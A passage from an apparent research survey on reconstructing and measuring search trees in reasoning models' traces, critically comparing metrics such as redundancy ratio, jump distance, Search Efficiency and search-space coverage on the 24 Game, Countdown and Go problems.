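Li and colleagues report 0.951 for the 24 Game and Zeng and colleagues report 0.943, but these figures measure different things, so they don't show that either extractor is better. The first is the share of acceptable labels in real traces, and the second is the similarity in shape between trees for specially written traces.

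### What agreement with annotators leaves open

Annotators and extractors both need rules for drawing a tree. If they follow the same rules, they will agree even if those rules describe the search badly. For instance, GPT-5 records a planned sequence of squares as alternative first moves. If the annotator did the same, the two trees would match, but both would misrepresent the plan. Such agreement is especially likely here because Chen and colleagues tuned GPT-5's prompt on human-annotated trees.

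The text may also be ambiguous, for example when a calculation would be legal from two earlier states. If the annotator and the extractor both attach it to the current line by default, they will agree on a parent that may be wrong. Each of the 140 four-in-a-row traces has only one human tree, so the validation doesn't show how often two people would agree, which makes it hard to say whether 0.956 is close to the best possible score.

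Average scores also don't show which traces contain the errors. In the four-in-a-row test, the larger disagreements occurred only in the longest traces, which had 40 to 60 nodes. Researchers are often most interested in these traces because they contain the most search. If one model searches much more than another, its trees will probably contain more mistakes. The validation used only ten traces per model, which is too few to measure that difference.

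### Testing an extractor on a known search

A stronger test would start with a search whose tree is already known, turn it into prose, and check whether the extractor can recover the tree. The extracted tree could then be compared with a record of the search, so no annotator would have to interpret the text.

Zeng and colleagues came close to this with their 82 traces for the 24 Game. They first constructed trees and routes with particular properties, such as a lot or a little exploration and verification. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a reasoning trace for each one, and people checked and corrected the results. The researchers chose this method partly because real 24 Game traces often have too many nodes for people to check by hand.

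The test is easier than extracting trees from real 24 Game traces, so the extractor's accuracy on those is probably below 0.943. The test can't measure how far below. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the test traces and extracted the trees from them, and it may phrase a return to an earlier state in a way that it can easily recognize. The test trees also have only 4 to 20 nodes, while the method is mainly used on long traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which often leave their returns unstated.

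In a harder version, the researcher could take searches that a program has run on Countdown puzzles, remove the node labels, and have a model unrelated to the extractor rewrite the steps as prose. The researcher could then vary the length of the search and how explicitly the text marks each return to an earlier node, to see which causes errors. A second test could use traces from models trained to write parent pointers, like those of Kang and colleagues. The researcher could delete the pointers, have the extractor infer each parent from the remaining text, and check its answers against the deleted pointers. These traces would come from a model's own search, although a model that has learned to write pointers may also phrase the rest of its text differently than other models do.

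### Summaries and hidden traces

An extractor can use only the text a model returns. Chen and colleagues left 13 models out of their tree analysis because those models returned only summaries. These include GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. The traces they could read came mainly from open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3-Max is an exception, with public traces but no public weights.

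Access seems to have narrowed at two companies. Zeng and colleagues could analyse traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-4 are among the 13 models that returned only summaries. Bai and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and again got only summaries from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but full traces from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. Most of the evidence from full traces therefore concerns open-weight models, which may search differently from proprietary ones. Providers can change what they return with each release, so access to later models may differ.

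Bai and colleagues' results show how difficult it is to interpret trees reconstructed from summaries. On the easy Go problems without a list of candidate moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the correct move 65% of the time and Kimi-K2.5 about 28%. Gemini's trees averaged 9.6 nodes and 2.1 first moves, compared with 24.7 and 6.4 for Kimi's. Gemini may have searched narrowly because it recognized the right move quickly. But its summaries averaged about 700 tokens and Kimi's traces about 31,000, so the summaries may have omitted most of the search.

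For this reason, Bai and colleagues warn readers not to compare tree sizes and token counts from summaries with those from full traces. A summary may also change the order of events. If the summarizer already has the answer, it may mention the winning move first, even if the model reached it late. The study's main efficiency score is higher when a model explores the correct move early, and it doesn't correct for reordering, so it may overstate how efficiently Gemini searched.

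## Measuring breadth, depth, revisits and redundancy

Most measures of a search tree are simple counts or ratios, but studies use different formulas for terms like "depth" and "redundancy". The invented trace for 3, 11, 11 and 12 is small enough to calculate these measures by hand. Its four completed attempts end in 26, 31, 24 and 26 again.

### Size and shape

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *STOP*, give the fullest set of formulas for size and shape. They train reasoning models on shortened versions of the models' own traces, and use the formulas to compare the trees before and after training. The depth of a node is the number of lines between it and the root. A node's branching factor is the number of its children. A node without children is a leaf, and all other nodes are internal. The main measures are:

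- node count = the number of nodes in the tree
- maximum depth = the depth of the deepest leaf
- mean leaf depth = the sum of the leaves' depths ÷ the number of leaves
- maximum width = the largest number of nodes at any one depth
- mean branching factor = the sum of the internal nodes' branching factors ÷ the number of internal nodes
- structural efficiency = the number of nodes on the longest path from root to leaf ÷ the node count

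Root breadth is the branching factor of the root, and it is the measure of most interest in board games. If each path gets its own node, the example has twelve nodes, four leaves, a root breadth of 3 and a maximum width of 4. Its maximum depth and mean leaf depth are both 3, its mean branching factor is 11/8 = 1.375, and its structural efficiency is 4/12 = 0.33.

Root breadth counts the opening moves but doesn't measure how evenly the model divides its effort among them. In the example, the branch under 11 + 11 holds five nodes and the other two hold three each. The mean branching factor adds no information to a table that already lists nodes and leaves. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the branching factors add up to the node count minus one, and their mean over the non-leaf nodes is (nodes − 1) ÷ (nodes − leaves).

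In the 24 Game, every completed attempt has a depth of 3, so depth can only distinguish finished attempts from unfinished ones.

Structural efficiency is highest, at 1, for a tree with a single path, even if that path leads to a wrong answer. A trace that tries two ways of starting and finds the right answer scores lower. The longest path doesn't have to contain the answer.

Xu and colleagues measure what they call grouped trees, which also differ from trees of moves. One node can hold several consecutive pieces of text with the same logical role. A line between two nodes means that one supports the other, for instance as evidence or as an elaboration, so depth is closer to the length of an argument than to a number of moves. A language model builds the tree by taking the pieces in order and adding each one below the current leaf, beside it, or beside one of its ancestors. A return to an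 earlier idea therefore becomes a new node, so these trees can't show revisits.

A person checked the labels on 463 pieces of text and agreed with 88.9% of them. The check didn't cover the links between nodes, which depth and breadth depend on.

Xu and colleagues also report two measures of balance from the study of evolutionary trees. The Sackin index is the sum of the leaves' depths, which is 12 in the example. The generalized Colless index compares the number of leaves under each pair of sibling nodes and adds up the differences. In the example it is 2, because the branch under 11 + 11 has two leaves and the other two branches have one each.

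Both indices grow with the size of the tree, which makes them hard to interpret. The Sackin index, for example, is the number of leaves times their mean depth. On mid-level problems from MATH-500, training reduced one model's average Sackin index from 30.9 to 16.7, but the mean depth only fell from 4.6 to 4.3, so most of the drop must come from having fewer leaves. Xu and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the trees became more balanced.

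Depth can also be a property of the problem. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu et al., 2026) generates logic problems from statements of the form "all dogs are vertebrates", so a program can work out every valid conclusion. A conclusion's depth is the fewest inference steps needed to reach it from the premises, so a model can't increase it by repeating itself or taking a roundabout route. On the hardest problems, which need eleven steps, Qwen3-235B-thinking reached an average depth of 10.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in its thinking mode reached 10.3, but Qwen used nearly five times as many tokens. This definition only works where a program can list the valid steps.

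### Moving between attempts

None of these measures uses the order in which the model visited the nodes. Zeng and colleagues get this order from their list of jumps and define three measures of movement.

The first is jump distance, the mean number of lines on the path between the final nodes of successive attempts. The path from 26 to 31 goes up two lines to 11 + 11 and down two, so the distance is 4. The path from 31 to 24 goes up to the start and down again, which gives 6. The jump from 24 to the last 26 is also 6, so the mean is 16/3, or 5.33.

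A high value is meant to indicate broad exploration, but it doesn't depend on how much the model explored. A trace with only two attempts, from different opening moves, would score 6, which is higher than the example's score. A long jump can also lead back to work the model has already done, as the last jump in the example does. A trace with one attempt, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's direct solution to this puzzle, has no pairs, so the formula divides by zero. If a researcher enters a zero for these cases, a model that often solves puzzles on the first try will appear to explore narrowly.

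The verification rate is the number of verification jumps divided by the total number of jumps. The example has fourteen jumps and no verification, so its rate is 0. If the model had added "yes, that's correct" after reaching 24, that would have added two verification jumps and raised the rate to 2/16 = 0.125. Recalculating 11/11 would also add two jumps, so a real check and a bare assertion can get the same score. The main text of the paper divides by all the jumps, but the formula in its appendix divides by one fewer, which would give 2/15 = 0.133.

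The forgetting rate is the share of traces in which the model calculates its way to a leaf it has already reached. A comparison on the example shows that this rate depends entirely on how the extractor identifies nodes. The table counts only completed attempts for the movement measures.

| Measure | Nodes identified by path | Nodes identified by state |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 12 | 10 |
| Root breadth | 3 | 3 |
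| Distinct completed leaves | 4 | 3 |
| Structural efficiency | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Jump distances | 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 6 |
| Successful attempts | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Attempts after the first correct one | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Revisited leaf (forgetting) | no | yes |

In the second column, merging the two arrivals at 4 and 22 turns the node for the last opening move, 12/3, into a leaf, although the model didn't stop there. Zeng and colleagues include unfinished leaves in their solution count, so their formula gives 4 where the table has 3. By the same definition, arriving at that node counts as an attempt, which lowers the success rate from 1/4 to 1/5 and the mean jump distance from 5.33 to 4.5.

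The forgetting rate counts a trace once, whether it repeats one leaf or fifty. It also excludes repeated intermediate steps, so it would not count the three times DeepSeek-R1 computed 10 − 8/2 = 6 and continued differently each time. Longer traces are more likely to be counted as forgetting, even when the chance of repeating an attempt is the same. If each new attempt had a 2% chance of repeating an earlier one, about 17% of traces with ten attempts would contain a repetition, compared with 63% of traces with fifty.

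Zeng and colleagues' six measures overlap considerably. For each measure, they estimated the share of its information that the other five already contain. On the 24 Game, this share ranged from 69% for the verification rate to 88% for the success rate. On MATH-500, it was only 10.5% for the verification rate but 94% for the measure of attempts after the first correct one. If two models differ on all six measures, those differences therefore amount to much less than six separate findings.

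### What counts as redundant

Researchers use "redundancy" for at least four things: repeated text, text with similar meaning, repeated states, and steps that the answer didn't need. These definitions classify different parts of the same trace as redundant.

In the example's eleven calculations, a program that looks for identical calculations finds two repeats, because "12 / 3 = 4" and "11 + 11 = 22" each occur twice. It misses the second 26 because the model writes 22 + 4 the first time and 4 + 22 the second. A program that compares states also finds two repeats: the second arrival at 4 and 22, and the 26 below it. It doesn't count the second 12 / 3, since this time that move leaves 4, 11 and 11, a state the model hadn't visited. The two methods agree on only one repeat, the second 11 + 11, which brings the model back to 4 and 22.

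A third method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. This could match 4 + 22 with 22 + 4. But different arithmetic moves, such as "11 + 11 = 22" and "11 × 11 = 121", may also have similar embeddings because their text is similar. The researcher has to choose how similar two passages must be to count as a repeat, and the measured redundancy depends on that threshold.

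ReEfBench combines two of these ideas in a redundancy score, which averages sentence repetition and logical-statement repetition after dividing each by a maximum to scale it from 0 to 1. On the hardest problems, Qwen3-235B-thinking scored 0.77 and Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode scored 0.28. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, since Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.59 with only about 700 tokens per problem. The maximum probably comes from the models being compared, in which case adding a very repetitive model would lower the other models' scores.

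Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, use the fourth meaning, steps that the answer didn't need. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who wrote ARBOR.) GPT-5 first splits a trace into steps, labels the role of each step, and finds the steps that state an answer. A program links each step to the next and then adds shortcuts:

- if a step corrects an earlier one, a shortcut goes around the error
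- if a check confirms a result, a shortcut skips the check
- if the model starts a new approach, a shortcut leads there from the point before the old one

The program lists the routes from the start to a correct answer, beginning with the shortest. GPT-5 reads the text along each route and accepts the first one from which the answer really follows. This route is the shortest effective path, and it gives the measure:

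redundancy ratio = (all steps − steps on the shortest effective path) ÷ all steps

If every calculation in the example counts as a step, three of the eleven steps are on the path, and the ratio is 8/11 = 0.73. But five of the eight redundant steps come before the model has found the solution, so they are unnecessary only in hindsight. The ratio therefore counts ordinary searching together with actual waste. In the 24 Game, every solution takes three moves, so the ratio for a successful trace with n calculations is always 1 − 3/n. It depends only on the trace's length and can't distinguish searching from waste.

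It is more informative on tasks where solutions differ in length. Li, Shi and colleagues tested 21 models on 896 problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 150 steps, and its shortest effective paths averaged about 12. Its redundancy ratio was 0.780, compared with 0.368 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.336 for gpt-oss-120b.

Gemini 3 Pro had an even lower ratio, 0.333, but this is probably weak evidence of how it searched. Its traces averaged only 10.7 steps yet used about 4,160 tokens, or roughly 390 tokens per step, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-R1. The steps likely came from a summary, which would leave out most repetition, and the token count from the full hidden trace.

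### Search Efficiency

The redundancy ratio treats all steps off the final path alike. Bai and colleagues instead measure how a model divides its effort among first moves in Go problems. Their score runs from 0 to 100:

Search Efficiency = 100 × (0.5 × (1 − SWR) + 0.3 × SFH + 0.2 × (1 − SCR))

The search waste ratio (SWR) reflects how much of the search goes into wrong first moves. Search first hit (SFH) is higher the earlier the model reaches the correct first move. Search correct rank (SCR) reflects that move's position among the candidates, and is lower the earlier it comes. The score gives equal weight to where the effort goes and how early the correct first move comes.

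The 24 Game example illustrates the arithmetic, with some assumed inputs. Of the eleven nodes below the root, eight lie under 11 + 11 or 12/3, which can't lead to 24, so let SWR be 8/11. The model tried the good opening, 11/11, second of three, so let SFH and SCR both be 0.5. The three parts then contribute 13.6, 15 and 10 points, for a score of 38.6. If the extractor merges repeated states, only six of nine nodes lie under the bad openings, and the score rises to 41.7 even though the text is the same.

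Bai and colleagues argue that Search Efficiency captures something important because it follows accuracy more closely than token efficiency does, but this is probably weak evidence.

 

Token efficiency is accuracy divided by the sum of accuracy and thousands of tokens, so it is close to 100 for any model that writes little. With a list of four candidate moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 99.0 on the easy problems to 98.5 on the medium ones, although its accuracy halved from 80% to 40%.

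Some of the link between Search Efficiency and accuracy also comes from the formula, because all three parts refer to the correct move. A model that never considers the correct move will score near zero and will almost certainly answer incorrectly.

Suppose two models search equally well whenever they consider the correct move. Their Search Efficiency scores then average 50 and they answer correctly half the time. When they don't consider the correct move, they score zero and fail. If the first model considers the correct move in 80% of problems and the second in 20%, their accuracies are 40% and 10%, and their average Search Efficiency scores are 40 and 10. Accuracy and Search Efficiency are perfectly correlated, but the models differ only in how often they consider the correct move, which may depend on Go knowledge.

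The published results partly fit this account. On easy problems, GLM-4.6V's accuracy fell from 31.0% to 2.4% and its Search Efficiency from 35.8 to 5.8 when it had to find its own candidates instead of choosing from a list. For the Go program KataGo, the score and the accuracy differ by at most 4.3 points in all six settings, so the score adds almost nothing. But the formula doesn't reduce to accuracy, because the two diverge for language models given a list of candidates. On the easy problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct more than twice as often as GLM-4.6V, but its score was only 47.3 compared with 35.8.

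A better test would be whether, among traces that consider the correct move, those with higher scores more often end in the right answer. Researchers could also measure how much effort went into the move the model finally played. That would describe how concentrated the search was without using the correct answer.

### Length and averages

Even with a fixed formula, a model's score depends on how the researcher combines its traces. For example, DeepSeek-R1's published redundancy ratio is 0.780, but its average step counts, 149.8 in total and 12.4 on the path, give 0.917. The published figure appears to be an average of each trace's own ratio, which gives every problem equal weight. Calculating the ratio from average counts instead gives long traces more weight because they contain more steps.

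Choosing between the average of ratios and the ratio of averages can reverse a ranking. Qwen3-Max's published ratio of 0.865 makes it look more redundant than DeepSeek-R1, but its average counts of 181.2 steps, 46.8 of them on the path, give 0.742, which makes it look less redundant. Both methods are valid. The average of ratios describes a typical problem, while the ratio of averages is closer to the share of total computation used for unneeded steps.

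The choice of traces also matters, because a shortest effective path exists only if the trace reaches a correct answer. If researchers leave out the failures, each model's average covers a different set of problems. A stronger model's average will include more hard problems, which usually take longer, so the model may seem more wasteful than a weaker one that failed them. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two models only on problems that both solved, but the result then applies only to the easier part of the test.

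### Whether a repeated check is waste

The hardest choice is how to count a check that confirms a result the model already had. In CoTJudger, the shortcuts skip every successful check, so any of these checks can be counted as redundant. Fu and colleagues count a sentence of reflection as effective only if it leads to a new or deeper conclusion soon afterwards, for example within five sentences. A check that finds nothing wrong will usually fail this test. Zeng and colleagues classify a return to a leaf by its labelled purpose. If the model returns to verify the leaf, the return adds to the verification rate, but if it recalculates the leaf without that purpose, the trace counts as forgetful. The final attempt in the example counts as forgetting because the model was looking for "another way", but the same arithmetic would have counted as verification if the model had written "let me double-check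 that 26".

In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues distinguish broad checks of little consequence, which a model scatters throughout its reasoning, from repeated checks of something it has already established. Repeated checks are easier to defend as a measure of waste, because the first check of a result can be worthwhile even when it finds no error.

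Suppose a model gets 5% of its results wrong and a check catches four out of five errors. The first check reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%. A second check that is just as good can remove at most one more percentage point, and will probably remove less, since a model that missed a mistake once may miss it again for the same reason. In 96% of cases the first check finds nothing, so a measure applied to one trace at a time will usually classify it as waste. To see its value, researchers would have to measure the share of errors that first checks catch across many traces, and count later checks separately.

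## Checking claimed exploration in Countdown and the 24 Game

The measures so far use only the trace, so they can show that a model made four attempts and repeated one result, but not how many attempts were possible. For Countdown and the 24 Game, a program can find this by listing every legal state and move, in well under a second for four numbers. This list is the puzzle's true search space, and a trace's coverage is the share of it that the trace visits.

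### The size of the search space

Four numbers form 6 pairs, and a player can combine each pair with 4 operations, which makes 24 opening moves. Three numbers then remain, with 3 pairs and 12 moves, and after that two numbers, with 1 pair and 4 moves:

(6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152

The figure 1,152 is the number of complete paths from the starting numbers to a single number. Qin and colleagues give the same figure, but call it "search paths" in one place and "nodes" in another. The full tree has 1,465 nodes: the start, 24 after one move, 288 after two and 1,152 after three.

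The number of paths grows quickly, since n numbers allow n! × (n − 1)! × 2^(n−1) of them. Five numbers allow 46,080 paths. *(The Final) Countdown* (Alliot, 2015) analyses the British television game that Countdown is named after, in which players get six numbers. Six numbers allow 2,764,800 paths, which a computer can still list.

The count of 1,152 assumes that each pair has only one difference and one quotient, for example the larger number minus or divided by the smaller. If both orders of subtraction and division count, each pair has six possible results instead of four, and the total is 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888. (Both totals are slightly too high for some puzzles, because they include division by zero.)

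The rule for division can decide whether a puzzle has a solution. The numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5 make 24 as 5 × (5 − 1/5), which requires dividing 1 by 5. A program that always divides the larger number by the smaller finds no solution and would reject a trace that contains the right answer. Many Countdown programs also forbid fractions. A checker therefore has to apply the rules given in the model's prompt.

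There are also fewer distinct states than paths. Of the 288 two-move paths, 96 combine two separate pairs, such as 11 + 11 and 12 / 3, and making the two moves in the opposite order gives the same state. Two moves can therefore lead to at most 240 states. Equal numbers reduce the count further. In the example puzzle with 3, 11, 11 and 12, the 24 opening moves lead to only 16 distinct states, because it makes no difference which 11 the player uses.

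For this reason, a coverage figure needs a statement of what it counts. The invented trace for that puzzle has these values:

| What counts | Visited | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete paths | 4 | 1,152 | 0.35% |
| Complete paths, with both orders of subtraction and division | 4 | 3,888 | 0.10% |
| Nodes, including the start | 12 | 1,465 | 0.82% |
| Different states after one move | 3 | 16 | 19% |

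The trace covers almost none of the complete paths but nearly a fifth of the possible first steps, so a researcher could make it look narrow or fairly broad by choosing which figure to report.

### Checking a trace step by step

Before it reads the trace, the checking program marks every state as viable or dead. It begins with the single-number states, of which only 24 is viable, and works backwards. A state with more numbers is viable if at least one of its moves leads to a viable state. The program should use exact fractions, because rounding may make a calculation like 8 / (3 − 8/3) differ slightly from 24.

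It then goes through the trace in order:

1. Read the next calculation and the result the model wrote.
2. Find a state that contains both numbers, trying the current state first and then the earlier ones. If no visited state contains both, the calculation is illegal.
3. Redo the arithmetic and compare the results.
4. Replace the two numbers with the result and look up the new state in the list.
5. Mark the state as new or repeated, and as viable or dead.
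6. If the text makes a claim, such as "this can't work" or "I have tried everything", compare the claim with the record so far.

For the invented trace, the program's record looks like this:

| Calculation | Numbers left | New or repeated | Viable or dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 + 11 = 22 | 3, 12, 22 | new | dead |
| 12 / 3 = 4 | 4, 22 | new | dead |
| 22 + 4 = 26 | 26 | new | dead |
| 22 − 3 = 19 | 12, 19 | new | dead |
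| 19 + 12 = 31 | 31 | new | dead |
| 11 / 11 = 1 | 1, 3, 12 | new | viable |
| 3 − 1 = 2 | 2, 12 | new | viable |
| 2 × 12 = 24 | 24 | new | goal |
| 12 / 3 = 4 | 4, 11, 11 | new | dead |
| 11 + 11 = 22 | 4, 22 | repeated | dead |
| 4 + 22 = 26 | 26 | repeated | dead |

The first move, 11 + 11, made 24 unreachable, so the next four calculations could not succeed. Nothing in the model's text indicates this until it reaches 26.

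The record also shows whether the model backtracked to a useful state. After reaching 26, it returned to 3, 12 and 22, which was also dead. The latest state that could still lead to 24 was the start. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to return to the latest state that can still be solved, because a shorter return stays inside the dead branch and a longer one discards useful steps. It uses exact checkers to grade every backtrack on a four-step scale from "invalid" to "perfect". The tasks are small Sudokus, stacking blocks and finding a route through a hidden graph, but the same grading would work for Countdown.

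Steps 2 and 3 each require a decision that the list of states doesn't determine. In step 2, a calculation may be legal from more than one earlier state, as "3 × 12 = 36" was in the earlier example. The program can try each reading and report a range of coverage values. In step 3, the model may write a wrong result and keep calculating with it, so its later states may not exist in the true search space. The program can follow the numbers the model wrote, but it should count those states separately, because otherwise a model could appear to explore widely by making mistakes.

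### Claims about having tried everything

Suppose the invented trace stopped after 31 and ended with "I've tried everything, so there is no solution." The program checks the two claims in this sentence separately. "There is no solution" is false because the starting state is viable. "I've tried everything" is false because the trace contains only two of 1,152 paths and one of 16 openings, and it would still be false if the puzzle had no solution.

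The same applies to verdicts on single branches. In the invented trace, "22 leads nowhere" would have been correct, but the written search would not have supported it.

Early reasoning models often claimed that solvable puzzles were impossible. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of 24 Games but only 27% of a harder set. The model rarely miscalculated an expression. It usually failed by concluding that no solution existed, although every puzzle had one. In March 2025, a quick test of o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 on the harder set found that this was again the most common failure, though some of the models got stuck in apparently endless reasoning instead. These scores show that the models' conclusions were wrong, but we would need to check their traces to tell whether they had skipped the branch containing the solution or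 reached it and misjudged it.

### Why low coverage may be a good sign

A model that solves a puzzle on the first attempt covers 1 of 1,152 paths, or 0.09%, the lowest coverage possible for a successful trace. If only one path led to 24, a solver that picked untried paths at random would need about 577 attempts on average. A model that reaches 24 in four attempts is therefore probably favoring promising moves, unless the puzzle has many solutions.

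A model can also rule out paths without writing them down. In the 24 Game, the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 1 can't make more than 4, so one sentence stating that limit rules out the whole search space. A program that counts calculations would record zero coverage and treat "there is no solution" as an unsupported claim, so someone has to read the argument to judge it fairly.

*Tree of Thoughts*-type systems need rules for skipping states because each state requires a call to a language model. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) examines a rule from classical planning that drops a state unless it contains some small combination of facts new to the search. For the 24 Game, this rule can safely discard 88.2% of the states on average. A solver that follows it could therefore leave most of the space unexplored without being careless.

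Which part of the search space a solver skips matters more. Qin and colleagues generate training searches with a depth-first program that adds up the numbers in each state and discards the state if the sum misses the target by more than the target itself. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a puzzle in which 10, 10, 4 and 6 make 16 as (10 × 10 − 4) / 6. After 10 × 10, the remaining numbers are 100, 4 and 6, and their sum misses 16 by 94, so the rule would discard a state that leads to a solution. The program could then try everything its rule allows and wrongly conclude that this opening fails. With such shortcuts and a limited budget, breadth-first and depth-first search each solve some puzzles that the other misses.

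Coverage is thus most informative when a model fails or claims that no solution exists. If the model missed the answer after visiting only three of sixteen openings, the record shows which thirteen it never tried. Low coverage in a successful attempt may reflect skill or luck, and researchers need many puzzles to tell them apart.

### Systematic search and wandering

The best-known argument that reasoning models search badly comes from Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*. They call an exploration systematic if it has three properties:

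- validity: every step follows the rules of the problem
- effectiveness: the exploration reaches at least one solution
- necessity: every state in it helps to reach a solution or to rule out a dead end

The invented trace passes the validity check if returning to an earlier state counts as a legal step. It also passes the effectiveness check, but it fails the necessity check if nodes with the same numbers count as one state, because the second arrival at 26 reaches no new dead end.

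These properties are useful to check, but together they don't quite capture what "systematic" usually means. A lucky guess has all three, while a model that tries the openings in perfect order but runs out of tokens just before the solution does not. Neither does a complete search of an unsolvable puzzle. Because successful searches fit the definition better, a finding that weaker models search less systematically is partly a result of their solving fewer problems.

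Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks for which a program can generate the correct procedure: counting a symbol in a string, finding the maximum in a moving window, counting islands on a grid, computing the edit distance between two strings, clustering points, factorizing numbers, listing permutations, and the 24 Game. The prompt lets the model think freely but requires it to write its steps in a fixed format in the answer. A rule-based program can then compare those steps with the correct ones, without using a language model to extract them.

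They found eight kinds of error. The table adds how each would look to a program checking a 24 Game trace.

| Error | What happens | In a 24 Game trace |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | the model leaves the problem space | it uses a number that isn't available |
| Procedure omission | it skips a necessary part of the space | it never enters a viable branch |
| Incorrect backtracking | it returns to a wrong or outdated state | it continues with numbers from two different states |
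| State revisitation | it returns to explored states | the same state appears again |
| Infinite self-loop | it repeats the same steps without end | a few states recur until the tokens run out |
| State staleness | it ignores the effects of earlier steps | it uses a number it has already combined |
| Execution error | it carries out a step wrongly | the arithmetic is wrong |
| Unfaithful conclusion | the conclusion doesn't match the trace | the summary leaves out attempts |

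In the 24 Game, a model can use an unavailable number because it disregards the rules (a boundary violation), returns to the wrong point in the search (incorrect backtracking) or fails to update the numbers after a change (state staleness). A program can find every such calculation, but it can't identify which of these errors caused it.

Lu and colleagues illustrate repetition with the numbers 2, 8, 12 and 13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet computed 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times, once with the terms rearranged, before it answered correctly with 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B made the same kind of error, but it went back and forth between two expressions about 90 times and used up its tokens without giving an answer.

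They also saw models drop a promising path halfway, but left this out of their list because it is hard to define and detect. Detection is easier when a program can check which states are viable. With 1, 7, 8 and 12, for instance, Li and colleagues found a trace in which the model gave up looking for a 2 to multiply by 12, although 8 − 7 + 1 = 2.

### How often models leave gaps

For the 24 Game, Lu and colleagues present individual traces but no error rates. They measured performance across problem sizes on the permutation task, where a model must list every distinct ordering of some numbers, some of which may be equal. The score is the fraction of these orderings that the model lists. They tested DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models distilled from it (8 and 14 billion parameters), QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3.

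All six models covered a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models' coverage fell sooner. Lu and colleagues conclude that current reasoning models wander rather than search systematically.

The decline is real, but it could have other causes. The three open models that Lu and colleagues ran themselves had a limit of 32,768 tokens. The required format has a line for every partial ordering and every return, so a list of a thousand orderings would probably not fit, even if the search was orderly. The score also depends on what the model reports in its answer. Lu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in the 24 Game but listed only a few when it had to summarize its attempts. A model that explores well but reports its search poorly would get a low score.

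The permutation task also has no dead ends, because every complete ordering is a solution. It therefore measures whether a model can list orderings without gaps or repeats. In the 24 Game, a model has to choose which branches to explore, and skipping a branch does no harm if it contains no solution.

The newest of the six models, o3, dates from April 2025. More recent studies have tested newer models, for example on Go problems (Bai and colleagues) and four-in-a-row games (Chen and colleagues). These studies use much larger search spaces and measure the shape of the search instead of its coverage, so they don't show whether newer models still leave such gaps.

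### A formula for wandering

Lu and colleagues support their argument with a simple model. A solver searches a tree in which every node has two children, and m of the leaves at depth d are solutions. At each decision, the solver keeps the branch it needs with probability q and otherwise overlooks it for good. The chance of finding at least one solution is then

p = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and m = 10, the chance of success is 0.99 at a depth of 20 but only 0.39 at a depth of 60. A solver that misses one branch in twenty would therefore solve nearly all the shallower problems but fail most of the deeper ones. Lu and colleagues mainly conclude that a benchmark of easy problems can hide a weakness that causes a sudden collapse on harder ones.

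The exact numbers depend heavily on the formula's assumption that the ten solutions are independent. Solutions in the same part of the tree share most of their decisions, and ten leaves can fit under one node four levels above the bottom. If all ten solutions were under such a node in a tree of depth 20, the solver would have to get 15 of the formula's 19 decisions right to reach it, so the chance of success would be at most 0.95^15, or 0.46, rather than 0.99.

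The meaning of q matters even more. Lu and colleagues describe 1 − q as the probability of omitting one of the two children. If the solver omits either child with equal probability, the omitted one is the child it needs only half the time, so a q of 0.95 gives a 0.975 chance of keeping the right branch. With that value in the formula, the chance of success at a depth of 60 rises from 0.39 to 0.92. (The exponent d − 1 is also odd, since the text speaks of d decisions, but this changes the result by less than 0.02.)

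The formula also assumes that an overlooked branch is never found later. In real traces, a model often returns to an earlier state and may then find a branch it missed the first time. The general shape of the curve still seems plausible, because small error rates do accumulate over many decisions. But the formula can't predict the depth at which a particular model will fail.

Four-number Countdown puzzles are only three moves deep, so even a careless solver has few chances to overlook the right branch. Good results on them are weak evidence that a model can search a deep tree.

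### Models trained on searches with a known tree

A few research groups have trained small models on written-out Countdown searches. Their traces label every state, so the check described above needs no extractor.

Gandhi and colleagues trained the Stream of Search model on searches generated by twelve variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, and only 57% of those searches reached the target. The 250-million-parameter model made about two arithmetic errors per trace but jumped to a node with no parent in only about one trace in a hundred, so keeping track of the tree was easier for it than arithmetic, at least in this labelled format.

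To test whether the model had copied one of the twelve programs, Gandhi and colleagues compared the states it visited with those each program visited on the same puzzle. They divided the number of shared states by the size of the larger search. The overlap was highest with a depth-first program (0.57) and lowest with a breadth-first program (0.27). The model seems to have mixed the strategies it saw in training.

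They then trained the model further on its own results, in one version by repeatedly retraining it on its correct traces and in another by rewarding correct and short ones:

| Model | Puzzles solved | States visited in successful traces | Arithmetic errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream of Search | 51.3% | 75.0 | 2.2 |
| after retraining on correct traces | 55.6% | 66.2 | 1.9 |
| after reward for correct and short traces | 56.5% | 64.7 | 0.7 |

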